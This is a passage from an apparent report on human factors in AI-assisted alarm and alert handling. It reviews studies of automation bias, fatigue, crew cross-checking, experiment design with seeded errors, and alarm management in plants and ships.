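These results are compatible with Tatasciore and Loft's if a deadline mainly replaces checking with agreement. Suppose an operator checks a share k of the aid's recommendations and accepts the rest unchecked. If she is right on a share m of the recommendations she checks, and the aid is right on a share r of all occasions, then

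accuracy = km + (1 − k)r

Suppose m is 90% and a deadline reduces the share she checks from 80% to 40%. If the aid is right 75% of the time, her accuracy falls from 87% to 81%. If the aid is right 95% of the time, her accuracy rises from 91% to 93%, because her checks introduced more errors than they removed. Hurried checks are probably less accurate too, which would lower m and both results somewhat.

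Checking alerts less is therefore most dangerous when most of them are false, as with the tank detector. An experimenter who tests the effect of a deadline with a highly reliable aid could easily miss this danger.

There is less evidence about decisions that involve a moral choice as well as a correct answer. *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making during Human-AI Interaction* suggests that time pressure may worsen over-reliance on AI in areas such as medicine and defence, but notes that this is under-researched.

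### Cyber alerts on a submarine

An operator's workload includes the alerts as well as her other duties. Conklin and colleagues describe a fire control technician on a submarine, who runs the combat system and helps track nearby vessels. In their proposal, the technician also watches a cybersecurity display for a network of nearly a thousand nodes. An alert about hidden malicious software appears in the same list as warnings about a full disk and outdated printer software. The technician can fix some problems, but others need a depot on shore. Some alerts come from the way the system was installed and will never clear.

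Conklin and colleagues expect the technician to learn which types of alert are almost always harmless and to close or ignore them. They also expect the workload to rise most sharply in five situations:

- when the submarine is defending itself
- when it travels at periscope depth or on the surface
- when the crew opens part of the hull, such as a torpedo tube
- when many other vessels are nearby
- when the submarine manoeuvres often

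Some of these are also situations in which an intrusion could do the most damage. If the submarine can't transmit, the technician can't ask specialists on shore for help. The argument is plausible, but the paper contains no data from operators and presents the link between these situations and poorer human review as a hypothesis. The plan is to test it against records from the submarine and measurements of how well people review alerts.

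The available figures suggest that many security teams on land cannot keep up with their alerts, even though they don't also have to run a submarine. Conklin and colleagues cite a 2023 report by Vectra AI, which sells threat-detection software. According to the report, teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day, or one every 19 seconds. They could not deal with 67% of them and said that 83% were false. On those figures, about 760 of a day's alerts would be true, and a team that chose at random which alerts to handle would leave about 510 of the true ones unanswered. Analysts presumably choose better than that. However, the 83% is what security staff reported, and they can't know how many of the alerts they never investigated were true.

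### A night without sleep

Smith and colleagues tested how fatigue affects people trained for the job. They had 41 active-duty personnel search sonar images of the sea floor during more than 24 hours awake, and analysed results from the 36 they could confirm had stayed awake. The images came from practice missions, with artificial targets added. The cueing aid drew a dashed circle around possible targets, and the operator accepted or rejected each cue. The aid made errors like those of systems already in use, at a rate that stayed the same all night. The researchers could not disclose that rate for security reasons.

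Each person completed four sessions, at 7 a.m., 6 p.m., 12.30 a.m. and 7 a.m. the next day. One of the first two sessions had no cues, and the other three had them. The table gives the results for the sessions with cues. The alertness score is estimated partly from a wristband's sleep records, and a score below 70 indicates impairment.

| | Rested (7 a.m. or 6 p.m.) | 12.30 a.m. | 7 a.m. next day |
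|---|---|---|---|
| Alertness score (0 to 100) | 83 to 87 | 69 | 58 |
| Minutes to finish | 103 | 84 | 73 |
| Main targets found | 79% | 81% | 78% |
| Correct cues rejected (disuse) | 22% | 17% | 19% |
| Wrong cues accepted (misuse) | 27% | 21% | 23% |
| Match between confidence and accuracy | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Confidence in false detections (1 to 5) | 2.11 | 2.19 | 2.46 |
| Trust in the aid (1 to 7) | 3.40 | 3.20 | 2.91 |

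The match between confidence and accuracy is the probability that an operator felt more confident about a randomly chosen correct detection than about a randomly chosen false one. A score of 0.5 would mean that a colleague could not use the operator's confidence to tell correct detections from false ones.

Fatigue had no clear effect on the operators' willingness to accept the aid's cues. They found about as many targets at the end of the night as at the start, in less time. But they became more confident in their false detections, while their confidence in correct ones stayed about the same. They also trusted the aid less, although it had not changed and they kept using it in much the same way.

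Operators' loss of judgement about their own certainty could matter a good deal, because commanders in real missions use an operator's confidence to decide what to send to confirm or destroy a suspected mine or other threat. An overconfident operator could lead a commander to send a vessel to investigate a rock. Control room supervisors rely on the same judgement when they ask an operator "are you sure?"

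The study can't show that the cues protected tired operators from mistakes, because nobody worked overnight without cues. Rested operators found 79% of the main targets with or without cues. In an earlier study, the same team found that trained operators kept up their performance overnight without cues. Smith and colleagues therefore think that expertise and practice explain the steady results better than the aid.

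The sessions with tired operators always came last, so practice could have hidden some harm from fatigue. Each person had only five main targets per session, so one extra miss lowered their hit rate by 20 percentage points, and a small average decline would have been hard to detect. The operators also had up to three hours for a task that took less than two on average, and a tired operator who has 12 seconds to decide might do much worse.

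### Laboratory stress and real danger

None of the experiments above put anyone in danger. Experimenters often use money to imitate high stakes. *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* varied the financial incentive attached to each decision in a vehicle task. Participants could check the aid's advice with a calculator, but using it carried a penalty.

When more money was at stake, participants checked more often, rejected more of the wrong advice and had a higher workload. High transparency reduced checking and removed the extra time participants spent on high-stakes decisions, but did not make their decisions more accurate.

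*Adaptable Automation Transparency* used a similar task with 73 undergraduates, who could earn a bonus of up to 30 Australian dollars. When they could choose how much the aid's display showed, they chose the fuller version on 41% of missions. They chose it more often for missions they found difficult, but the stakes did not affect their choice.

In the calculator experiment, high stakes led to more checking, the opposite of what theory predicts for severe fear. A small sum of money may make people careful without frightening them, and participants could stop to use a calculator. These experiments can't settle whether an operator who fears that a tank is about to implode is more likely to become careful too or to do the first thing that seems likely to help.

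Fatigue is easier to reproduce. Smith and colleagues' participants had been awake all night, although no lives depended on the sonar images. The radar records of air traffic controllers come from work with real aircraft, where a mistake could have killed people, but they include few conflicts that surprised a controller.

### Why two people can make the same mistake

Control rooms, ships and airliners seldom leave an emergency to one person. A second person could prevent many errors if the two made their decisions independently. If each accepted 40% of wrong recommendations, both would accept only 16%. In practice, the second person often knows what the first has decided, so the share of wrong advice that gets past both is

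share the first accepts × share the second accepts after the first has accepted

If the second person accepts 80% of the wrong recommendations that the first has accepted, the crew will act on 32% of all wrong recommendations, which is not much better than the 40% for one person alone.

In an experiment published in 2000, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and colleagues tested whether a second person reduces automation bias. Two-person teams and people working alone monitored simulated systems with an automated aid. The teams were just as likely as individuals to miss a problem the aid failed to report, and to follow the aid when other information contradicted it.

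In 2001, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested professional aircrews in a flight simulator and found that automation bias persisted in crews too. One simulated event was a false warning of an engine fire. As in an earlier study of pilots flying alone, some of the professionals later remembered signs of a fire that had never appeared. Such a false memory could defeat a cross-check, because the colleague a pilot asks for confirmation may have made the same mistake.

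Both experiments are old, and simulated cockpits of that period had nothing like a language model's written rationale. They are still strong evidence against assuming that a second person's presence is enough to catch errors. The crew's displays, ranks and duties probably affect whether the second person checks separately.

A shared display lets the supervisor see the same pressure trend as the operator and question her interpretation. But a stuck transmitter will mislead them both unless one of them checks an independent reading, such as the valve's actual position.

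A supervisor can use rank to settle a disagreement quickly, which is useful when the tank has six minutes left. The supervisor can also tell someone to check before the crew acts. But a junior operator may keep quiet about doubts once the supervisor has accepted the diagnosis. A supervisor may also accept a tired operator's false detection because the operator sounds sure.

Dividing the work can give one person time to check while another controls the pump. It fails when each assumes the other has compared the readings, and the two may then check less in total than one person who knows she is alone. They also need time to talk, and a 12-second deadline leaves little.

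Researchers are testing whether a digital assistant could help airlines fly with one pilot instead of two. *Testing a new digital assistant for pilots*, an article from CORDIS, the European Union's research information service, describes simulator trials of an assistant called AIR-DA. The researchers recorded the pilots' decisions and studied their workload, situation awareness and trust, but were still analysing the data when the article appeared. The aircrew experiments suggest that removing the second pilot may not make automation bias much worse. But it would leave the remaining pilot with more work.

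### Daphne in the laboratory and the habitat

Daphne, the spacecraft assistant that Dutta and colleagues later used to compare basic and advanced explanations, is one of the few aids tested with both individuals and crews. An earlier version, Daphne-AT, monitors life-support readings such as oxygen and carbon dioxide and alerts the crew when one leaves its normal range. It then suggests possible causes and gives the procedure for dealing with the problem. Selva, Josan and colleagues report in *Virtual Assistant for Anomaly Resolution in Long Duration Exploration Missions* that most of its answers come from a knowledge graph, a network of several hundred linked items. They built it largely from the procedures of the habitat where they later tested the assistant.

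In the laboratory study, 12 graduate students at Texas A&M University worked alone in a virtual-reality copy of that habitat. Each handled five anomalies with Daphne and five without it, in two sessions of equivalent difficulty. With Daphne, they resolved more anomalies in less time and reported a lower workload. Their overall situation awareness did not change significantly, although their ratings for understanding and for demands on their attention improved. *Results from First Laboratory Testing of Virtual Assistant Daphne AT* (Josan et al., 2022) concluded that Daphne would be a valuable tool for crews, especially in critical tasks when time is short.

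The habitat is NASA's Human Exploration Research Analog (HERA), where volunteers live in isolation as if on a space mission. Daphne was part of a campaign of 45-day missions there. NASA's *HERA Crew Members Enjoy a Meal Together* reports that the first mission, a simulated trip to Mars's moon Phobos, began on 1 October 2021 with four crew members. Each crew member worked alone on six anomalies, three with Daphne and three without. The whole crew then worked together on six harder ones, again with Daphne for half.

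After that mission, Selva and colleagues reported that all their results so far, including laboratory results, showed significant improvements with Daphne. Texas A&M Engineering later reported that, over the full campaign, Daphne made no significant difference to how long the habitat participants took to resolve anomalies.

The campaign almost certainly had 16 participants, although a Texas A&M Engineering news article mentions eight crews of four, which would make 32. *Effects of Using a Virtual Assistant on Human Trust in Automation* (Josan, 2024) reports 16 participants over four missions. This fits the four people in the first mission, and another experiment in the same campaign also reported 16 crew members over four missions.

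Daniel Selva, who led the research, thinks differences in training and experience partly explain why the habitat results differed from the laboratory ones. The habitat crews included engineers and pilots, and they had more time with Daphne and more practice resolving anomalies than the students. They may also have had less to learn from Daphne, since much of its knowledge came from the habitat's own procedures. An assistant can save a student a lot of time searching for the right procedure, but a trained crew member may already know where to look.

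The habitat study was also too small to rule out a useful benefit, particularly for crews. If Daphne had no effect, there would still be a one-in-eight chance that all four crews would be faster with it or all four slower. So if the researchers had counted only which condition was faster, even the same result from all four crews would have been weak evidence. Analyzing the times in more detail could detect smaller differences, but repeating scenarios with the same four crews can't fully replace testing more crews.

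The participants also rated their trust in Daphne with a standard questionnaire. Josan (2024), in *Evaluation of Trust in a Virtual Assistant Utilized for Enhancing Crew Autonomy*, calls the students novices and the habitat participants experts, and gives these averages:

| | Average trust score | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Students working alone | 30.67 | 2.83 |
| Habitat participants working alone | 25.95 | 3.03 |
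| Habitat participants in groups of four | 30.60 | 3.14 |

When they worked alone, the experts seem to have trusted Daphne less than the students did, but about as much when they worked in a group. Both differences are under five points, with standard errors of about three, so either could easily be due to chance. If trust did rise in groups, the crew members may have reassured one another, or welcomed the help more because the group's anomalies were harder. In at least the first mission, the group sessions also came after the individual ones, so the crew had used Daphne for longer by then.

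## How a test is designed and what it measures

Designers can rule out many doubts about a result, such as those about the crews' trust in Daphne, by planning for them before the test begins. The experiments in the simulated formaldehyde plant are a good case to study because the team published its design, its measures and an account of what went wrong.

### From the job to the simulator

Designers start with a task analysis, which breaks the operator's job into steps and lists what she needs for each. For the nitrogen alert, the steps run from noticing the chime to regulating the pump. The designers note where the operator can find the evidence, how long each step takes and what could go wrong. The experimenters also use the analysis to score her responses. Without it, they would have to decide afterwards whether an operator who waited two minutes was checking or had frozen.

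Test scenarios then make these steps harder. *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) uses three. In the first, the tank's automatic pressure control fails and the operator has to set the nitrogen flow by hand. In the second, the primary nitrogen supply fails. In the third, a cooling fault threatens to overheat the reactor. The operator can't repair the fault from the control room, so she has to keep the reactor stable for 18 minutes during an alarm flood.

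A simulator has to reproduce whatever affects the decision, such as the timing of alerts, the evidence for and against them and the results of a wrong action. The formaldehyde simulator had six plant sections, 80 alarms and three screens. Participants worked alone, although the third scenario required them to call a supervisor. The simulator could therefore test an operator's diagnosis but not how a crew divides the work.

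Each session took about two hours, half of it training. Each of the 92 participants, mostly students, used one of four configurations:

| Group | Alarm list | Procedures | AI aid | People in the log analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All white | Paper | No | 22 |
| 2 | Coloured by priority | Paper | No | 23 |
| 3 | Coloured by priority | On screen | No | 21 |
| 4 | Coloured by priority | On screen | Yes | 21 |

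Each group had one more form of support than the group before it, so the fair test of the AI is to compare group 4 with group 3. A comparison with group 1 would also include the benefits of coloured alarms and on-screen procedures. The AI aid itself had several features, and this design can't show which of them helped.

### Seeding errors

None of the scenarios included a deliberately wrong suggestion from the AI. In *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024) treated the AI's recommended settings as ideal and measured how far participants strayed from them. The experiment can therefore show how the aid affects people when it is right, but testing whether they would notice a wrong suggestion would require scenarios with deliberate errors.

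An operator must have a fair chance of catching a seeded error. If a stuck transmitter causes a false alert, another instrument has to show the true pressure. Otherwise, accepting the alert is reasonable, and experimenters should not count it as automation bias. The errors should also resemble those the detector makes when it runs on live data in shadow mode. Participants should know that the system can be wrong, but not when or how often.

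Suppose eight groups of operators each receive 20 alerts over two hours. In four groups, 16 alerts are true and four are false, so the PPV is 80%. In the other four, the numbers are reversed and the PPV is 20%. All groups receive the same eight test alerts, four true and four false, and the experimenters analyse only the responses to these. The other 12 alerts set the PPV, and several come at the start so that operators get to know the system first. Because every group receives 20 alerts, the number of alerts can't explain a difference in responses between the high-PPV and low-PPV groups. Operators in the low-PPV groups have fewer real faults to fix, though, so they need some routine work to make up the difference in workload.

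Each of the four groups at a given PPV sees a different kind of rationale with the test alerts:

| Rationale | True alert: the supply valve has failed | False alert: transmitter 2 has stuck |
|---|---|---|
| None | "Tank pressure alert" | "Tank pressure alert" |
| Unclear | "Anomaly score 0.86, variables 4, 9 and 11" | "Anomaly score 0.86, variables 4, 9 and 11" |
| Accurate | "Nitrogen flow low although valve set to open" | "Pressure low on transmitter 2" |
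| Wrong | "Pump probably running too fast" | "Primary supply valve probably failed" |

Operators who saw only wrong rationales would soon stop reading them, so the groups with wrong rationales and those with accurate ones all see accurate rationales with the other 12 alerts.

| Question | Comparison | Main measure |
|---|---|---|
| Do frequent false alarms make operators ignore true alerts? | PPV of 20% against 80%, no rationale | True test alerts acted on, and how fast |
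| Does an accurate rationale help them tell true alerts from false ones? | Accurate against none, at each PPV | True and false test alerts acted on |
| Is an unclear rationale worse than none? | Unclear against none, at each PPV | The same, plus time spent checking |
| Does a convincing wrong rationale hide a false alarm? | Wrong against none, at each PPV | False test alerts acted on |
| Can an accurate rationale make up for frequent false alarms? | Its benefit at a PPV of 20% against its benefit at 80% | True test alerts acted on |

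Researchers cross the two factors to answer the last question. Suppose an accurate rationale raises the share of true alerts acted on from 95% to 97% when the PPV is 80%, and from 70% to 88% when it is 20%. The gain is 18 percentage points at the lower PPV but only two at the higher one, so researchers who tested only at the higher PPV might conclude that rationales hardly matter.

Measuring the difference between two gains takes about four times as many people as measuring a simple difference between two groups with the same precision. It involves four groups instead of two, and because each adds its own random variation, each group also needs about twice as many people.

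### What the logs measure

Amazu and colleagues took most of their measures from the simulator's log. In the tank scenarios, reaction time ran from the fault until the participant switched the nitrogen valve to manual, and recovery time ran until the low-pressure alarm cleared. Group 3 took an average of 276 seconds to react in the first scenario and 267 in the second, while group 4, with the AI, took 107 and 63. Part of this gain comes from the AI's early warning, so the shorter times don't show that people made the same decision faster.

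The comparisons between neighbouring groups involved 96 statistical tests. With no real differences at all, about five of them would be expected to fall below the usual threshold of p = 0.05. Dividing 0.05 by 96 gives a much stricter threshold of about 0.0005, which helps to sort the findings:

| Finding | p | How reliable |
|---|---|---|
| AI group reacted and recovered faster in both tank scenarios | Below 0.0005 | Reliable for these participants |
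| AI group had fewer alarms in the first scenario | Below 0.0005 | Reliable for these participants |
| AI group had fewer alarms in the second scenario | 0.008 | Suggestive |
| AI group had less serious outcomes in the second scenario | 0.004 | Suggestive |
| Coloured alarms reduced errors in the third scenario | 0.034 | Weak |
| AI reduced the error rate in any scenario | 1, 1 and 0.18 | Not shown |

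The AI made people faster but did not measurably reduce the share who failed. An experiment needs roughly 75 people per group, far more than the 21 here, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the error rate from 20% to 5%.

Some of the measures' names are misleading. "Accuracy" was the squared distance between a participant's setting and the middle of the recommended range, so 0 was a perfect score. The team also filled in six missing values with this perfect score. For "overall performance", the team ranked recovery times in the tank scenarios and labelled everyone slower than the median "poor", so about half the participants would have been labelled poor even if all had saved the tank. In the third scenario, "response time" meant how long a participant kept the reactor's cooling under control, so longer was better. In the paper's discussion, the team nevertheless treats group 2's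 longer time as a drawback.

The basic result of a test with seeded errors is the share of right advice and the share of wrong advice that operators accept. From these, an analyst can calculate the operators' sensitivity (d′) and response bias (c). Reports should give response times separately for true and false alerts, because a fast response to a false alert may mean that the operator skipped the check. Operators who never respond have no response time, so an average that leaves them out will make the group look too fast.

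Checking is harder to score. Amazu and colleagues counted how many plant displays each participant opened and took a high count as a possible sign of poor situation awareness, but a careful operator might also open several. In the crossed design, a better measure would be whether the operator, before acting on the alert, looked at the one instrument that could refute it.

### Workload and situation awareness

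In the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), people rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration. Averaging the six ratings gives an overall score. The index is quick to use, but people answer from memory, and one score for a 15-minute scenario can hide two minutes of overload. The ratings can also reflect how well the scenario turned out. Abbas and colleagues state in their abstract that the AI decreased perceived workload, but the overall difference between groups 3 and 4 was not significant. Only frustration was clearly lower with the AI.

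To measure situation awareness with the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), an experimenter freezes the simulator, blanks the screens and asks operators questions such as "What is the tank pressure?" and "Where will it be in two minutes?" The experimenter can then compare the answers with the simulator's values. However, the freeze interrupts the work, and the questions may teach operators what to watch. SAGAT also relies on memory, so an operator who knows where to find a value but doesn't remember it can score poorly.

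The Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART) relies on people's own ratings after the scenario:

SART = understanding − (demand on attention − supply of attention)

People can't report what they failed to notice. An operator who confidently blamed the pump for a valve failure could rate her own understanding highly. Demand is also similar to workload, so the score mixes the two.

In their formaldehyde study, Abbas and colleagues used SART and the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), in which an experimenter asks questions while the simulator keeps running. The AI group scored significantly lower on SPAM, but the groups did not differ significantly on SART. Abbas and colleagues claim in their abstract and conclusion that situation awareness improved, but they report in their results and discussion that it was lower with the AI.

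The lower SPAM score is also doubtful, because the groups answered different questions. As Amazu and colleagues explain, the experimenters asked participants without the AI which alarm they should check first and why, while the corresponding question for the AI group was what the decision support system was about. The AI group also got its first question as early as the second minute, compared with about the sixth for the others. Researchers scored the spoken answers from 1 to 5, and they presumably knew who had the AI. People who follow a shortened procedure may well understand less of what is happening, but to test this, experimenters would have to ask everyone the same questions and use scorers who don't know which group each answer came from.

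Asking questions during the task can also change it. *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) reports that some participants found the SPAM questions intrusive, especially when they were short of time or facing many alarms. They treated the questionnaires after each scenario as a rest.

### Trust, eye movements and heart rate

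Abbas and colleagues found that a participant who relied on the on-screen procedures instead of the AI's suggestions, and failed, still rated trust in the AI higher than a participant who had followed it. They suggest that the first participant thought, in hindsight, that following the AI would have gone better. Predicting behaviour from the trust ratings would have given the wrong answer for both people.

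In the AI group, participants who reported more trust tended to react faster. But they rated their trust only after all three scenarios, so a good result may have raised it. A single rating also can't show when people use an aid. Amazu and colleagues saw some participants turn to the AI only when they realised they had no time for the full procedure. Even a perfect measure of trust would not show whether operators accept correct advice and reject wrong advice. Ratings can still help explain behaviour, for example when operators reject sound advice and report that they distrust the system.

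Eye-tracking glasses can show whether someone looked at the evidence, but an operator can look at a gauge without taking in the reading. In a study by Abbas and colleagues, heat maps of gaze during critical alarms showed that participants with the AI looked more at its suggestions and less at the procedures. They also looked at each point for longer and had smaller pupils, which the researchers interpret as focused attention on a less demanding task. But long fixations can also be a sign of confusion, and pupils shrink in brighter light.

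People with the AI had a lower heart rate, which suggests less stress, but higher skin conductance, which usually suggests more. Neither difference is reliable. The p-value for heart rate was 0.05 in one statistical test and 0.09 in another, and the results for skin conductance and temperature were weaker. The team had usable watch data from only 14 people without the AI and 17 with it.

### Predicting a failed response from the logs

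Operators are unlikely to wear eye trackers on every shift, but plants already log operators' actions. So Amazu and colleagues looked for warnings of failure in reaction time, response time, the displays and procedures opened, and the alarms silenced and acknowledged. They selected the useful measures with logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of measures into a probability of error. They then built a Bayesian network, which models how the measures depend on one another and can still give an estimate when some data are missing.

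The logs can give some indication of who is struggling. Abbas and colleagues found that participants who strayed further from the AI's recommended settings took longer to react and recover, and this link held after correction for multiple tests. Participants who performed better overall also recovered faster, but that is true almost by definition because the performance score was based on recovery times.

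They also used second-by-second logs to train a hidden Markov model, which infers an unobserved state from a sequence of readings. In the third scenario, it predicted which operators would fail with 95.8% accuracy, in some cases well before the failure. Its inputs included plant readings as well as the operator's actions, so some of that accuracy may have come from detecting a reactor that was already in trouble. Before a control room relies on such a model, it needs to be tested on operators whose data were not used to build it.

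### Observation and debriefing

Logs often don't show why someone acted. One participant meant to close a display but pressed the emergency shutdown button, which looks the same in the log as a decision to shut down the plant. The team had changed that button's colour after an earlier mix-up, but the new blue matched the close button. Other participants didn't notice the AI's suggestion at first, or stopped using it because they thought it conflicted with the full procedure.

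In the third scenario, the supervisor told participants to concentrate on the reactor alarm, but all of them dealt with other alarms as well. When every participant departs from the expected response, the designer should consider whether that response is realistic before counting the departures as errors.

In a good debriefing, the experimenter replays the important moments and asks the operator what she saw, what she expected and why she acted. The experimenter should reveal which alerts were false only after hearing her answers, because people easily change their explanations once they know. Working operators in particular need to hear about the seeded errors before they leave, or they might go back to the plant distrusting a system because of mistakes the experimenters put there.

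### Why behaviour in a test may differ from behaviour at work

Chemical engineering students understand the process but have few of the habits that come from years of answering alarms. They may also benefit more from an aid, as the gap between Daphne's laboratory and habitat results suggests. Experienced operators might catch a wrong suggestion sooner, or trust their own first diagnosis too much. A test for a particular plant should therefore use the people who will operate that plant.

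Events are also far more frequent in a simulator. The tank detector's fourteen months include ten real failures, while the crossed design has at least four in two hours. Operators who expect trouble watch more closely, so they will probably respond faster than they would on a quiet night shift. Long, uneventful sessions would be more realistic, but they are expensive. False alarms also take up session time, and reproducing the tank detector's PPV of 9% with only four true alerts would require about 40 of them.

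Participants may use a new aid more than they otherwise would because they know the experimenters are interested in it, or they may avoid it because it is unfamiliar. Many participants in the formaldehyde plant preferred the on-screen procedures to the AI, but they had an hour of training, so it is hard to say whether that preference would last.

Behaviour also changes with repeated exposure, which most of the trials in Wang and Baiocchi's review left out. An aid can affect the current decision and also change how well the operator handles later ones. If Y is the share of alerts that operators handle correctly after many alerts, then

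immediate effect = Y (aid before, aid now) − Y (aid before, no aid now)

carry-over effect = Y (aid before, no aid now) − Y (no aid before, no aid now)

total effect = immediate effect + carry-over effect

Suppose operators who have used an aid for months handle 88% of alerts correctly with it and 70% when it is switched off, while operators who never had it handle 80% correctly. The immediate effect is 18 percentage points (88 − 70), the carry-over effect is −10 (70 − 80) and the total effect is 8 (88 − 80). A trial that gave people the aid and then took it away would measure a gain of 18 points, but the plant would gain only 8, and its operators would do 10 points worse than before whenever the aid failed.

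Experimenters often give half of the participants the aid first and the other half the aid second. This balances the effects of practice and fatigue, but carry-over can still distort the result, because losing an aid may change people differently from gaining one. The formaldehyde team avoided this problem by giving each person only one configuration, but everyone did the three scenarios in the same order, from easiest to hardest. Practice in the first may have helped in the second, which called for similar actions. The AI's advantage faded in the third, which was the most complex and the only one with an alarm flood. Tiredness could also explain this, because the third scenario always came last. Varying the order would have helped to separate these explanations.

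### Small trials and rare failures

Suppose 12 crews each face a nitrogen failure in the simulator and all of them save the tank. If the true failure rate is p, the chance that none of n crews fails is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still compatible with the result, at one-sided 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Crews tested, with no failures | The true failure rate could still be |
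|---|---|
| 12 | 22% |
| 21 | 13% |
| 59 | Just under 5% |
| 299 | Just under 1% |

Even if all 12 crews in a test succeed, the true failure rate could still be more than one in five. Showing that the rate is below 5% takes 59 crews with no failures, or 93 crews with one failure.

Running more scenarios with the same crews helps less than it seems to. If 12 crews each complete five scenarios, the trial has 60 results, but a crew that handles one fault well will probably handle the next one well too. With a correlation of 0.3 between a crew's results, the 60 results are equivalent to about 27 independent ones, and the failure rate could still be about 10%. This estimate also applies to the plant only if the crews and faults tested are typical of it. Results from 12 crews of volunteers who expect trouble may be a poor guide to how an ordinary crew performs at 4 a.m.

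Small trials are much better at finding common problems. If a confusing rationale misleads a quarter of all crews, there is a 97% chance that it will mislead at least one crew in a trial of 12. A trial of that size is therefore worth running early, while the designers can still change the display. But if no crew fails, the trial shows only that the failure rate is probably below 22% under the test conditions.

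## Redesigning alerts and displays

If an early trial shows that crews ignore true alerts or act on false ones, designers can still change the system before it goes live. They can fix the causes of unnecessary alerts, withhold some alerts, show how likely each alert is to be true, show the evidence behind it, or change what the system recommends. Fixing the causes should come first, because it can remove false alerts without hiding true ones.

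### Repairing the cause

*Effective alarm management in the maritime industry* (2026), from Lloyd's Register, which inspects and certifies ships, draws on more than 40 million alarm-related events collected from 11 working ships over more than 2,000 days. Marine Link's *Research Shows Alarm Overload is Undermining Safety at Sea* (2026) reports that fewer than half of the ships met the recommended limit of 30 alarms an hour. On ships with unattended engine rooms, alarms disrupted 63% of rest periods. The Maritime Executive's *LR* (2026) reports that crews thought fewer than 10% of alarms were worth acting on.

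Some of the published figures are hard to reconcile. Cruise ships had up to 2,600 alarms a day, yet the highest peak was 4,691 in ten minutes. The daily figure may be an average, or the peak may count something else.

The limit of 30 an hour comes from the alarm-management standards of land-based industry. The study applied several standards, including two of these: IEC 62682, an international standard for alarm systems in process plants, and EEMUA 191, a guide from an association of companies that use engineering equipment. Under this approach, an alarm is a signal that requires a response. A company starts by writing an alarm philosophy. ABS, another organisation that certifies ships, describes this as a set of principles for configuring, prioritising and managing alarms.

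Engineers then review the alarms one by one. For low pressure in the methanol tank, for example, they would record the likely causes, what happens if nobody acts, the correct response and how long the operator has. The last three determine the alarm's priority. If nobody can name a response, the signal should go in a log and not sound an alarm. Once the plant is running, engineers count alarms per hour, look for alarm floods and list the most frequent alarms. A ship could meet a limit on alarms per hour even if every alarm were false, because the limit controls only the load on the crew.

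In a pilot project on one cruise ship, engineers cut the number of alarms by almost 50% in six months without new technology, by correcting valve installations, replacing faulty sensors and tuning existing systems. A few faults often cause many of the alarms, and Lloyd's Register calculated that dealing with the ten most frequent ones could cut the total by nearly 40%. Lloyd's Register's *How the maritime industry can address alarm fatigue* reports that a 32% cut was possible on a cruise ship in the first seven days. It adds that such repairs need determined senior managers and a crew with enough time and resources.

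A pilot study on one ship, apparently without a comparison ship, is limited evidence because a change of route or season could also change the number of alarms. Engineers can check directly whether a new sensor has stopped the false readings, but it is less clear how much the crew's responses would improve. If 10 of every 100 alarms deserve action and repairs remove 50 of the others, still only 20% of the remaining alarms deserve action.

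Lloyd's Register warns that removing alarms or changing their settings before fixing the process could hide underlying faults. Some crews already have a similar problem when they silence an alarm without acknowledging it, which stops it from repeating but also keeps it from sounding again if the situation gets worse.

### Holding alerts back

Some unnecessary alerts remain even when all the equipment works. A reading that hovers around its limit can set off the same alarm repeatedly, which engineers call chattering. They can add a time delay, so that the alarm sounds only if the reading stays past its limit for, say, 20 seconds, but this gives the operator 20 seconds less to respond to a real failure. They can also add a dead band, so that the reading has to return well inside the limit before the alarm clears and can sound again.

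Alarm limits can also change with the plant's operating state. If a technician lowers the tank pressure for maintenance, a state-based alarm system uses a different limit during the work. This prevents a nuisance low-pressure alert, but a nitrogen failure during maintenance may then go unnoticed. A later failure may also be missed if nobody switches the system back. Hospitals could similarly base each patient's alarm limits on that patient's vital signs from the first day.

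Engineers can also group alarms that usually occur together. Herdt and colleagues review studies in which two main alarms would have been enough to represent a three-day flood of alarms, and in which a model of how faults spread cut alarms on helicopter flights by 80%. These figures don't measure how well people handled the remaining alarms. Grouping can also hide a second fault. If a nitrogen failure normally sets off a pump alarm, the console may put that alarm in the nitrogen group even when the pump itself has failed.

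Operators, who know which alarms are useless at the moment, sometimes set their own limits and filters. Herdt and colleagues note that this sometimes leads to more missed events and gives operators the extra work of reconfiguring the alarms.

Herdt and colleagues tested whether an eye tracker could identify alarms that the operator already expects. If a participant looked at a reading at least twice between four seconds and one second before its alarm, the system could mute the alarm by dropping the chime and showing a yellow outline instead of a yellow highlight. They tested three versions of the system, each with a further condition for muting. One required the reading to be near its limit, another required it to be fluctuating strongly, and the third required a forecast that it would cross the limit.

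The participants, 24 engineering students, predicted alarms while keeping the water level in a tank within a set range. None of the three versions significantly improved their control of the tank, but overall the students preferred these versions to a standard alarm. Muted alarms tended to be ones the students had correctly predicted (odds ratio 3.9), so eye movements give some indication of what a person expects. But an operator may look at the pressure twice without noticing that it is falling, and the system would then remove the chime when she needed it most. The outline reduces this risk without eliminating it. A test of such a system should therefore count how many muted alarms surprised the operator.

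An AI system could filter alarms using much more information than a single reading. Bye suggests that a language model might advise operators during alarm floods, in addition to their own analysis. He points out that operators often recognise the plant's state from the pattern of its alarms. A filter that deletes alarms could destroy that pattern, which an adviser leaves on the screen. Bye lists open questions about the idea, such as whether the model would always have to be right, and reports no trial of it.

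A filter can remove true alarms along with false ones. Suppose a filter removes 90% of the tank detector's false alarms and 5% of its true ones. About half of the remaining alerts would be true, but the system would miss about 6% of nitrogen failures instead of 1%. Raising the detector's threshold had almost the same effect, so the filter is worth adding only if it uses evidence the detector lacks, such as the maintenance schedule.

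Bye also notes that when AI runs in parallel with conventional systems, engineers can rely on the conventional ones to show that the plant is safe. For the tank, they could keep the fixed low-pressure alarm outside the filter. If the filter wrongly hid an alert, the crew would lose some warning time but would still hear this last alarm.

### Grading alerts by likelihood

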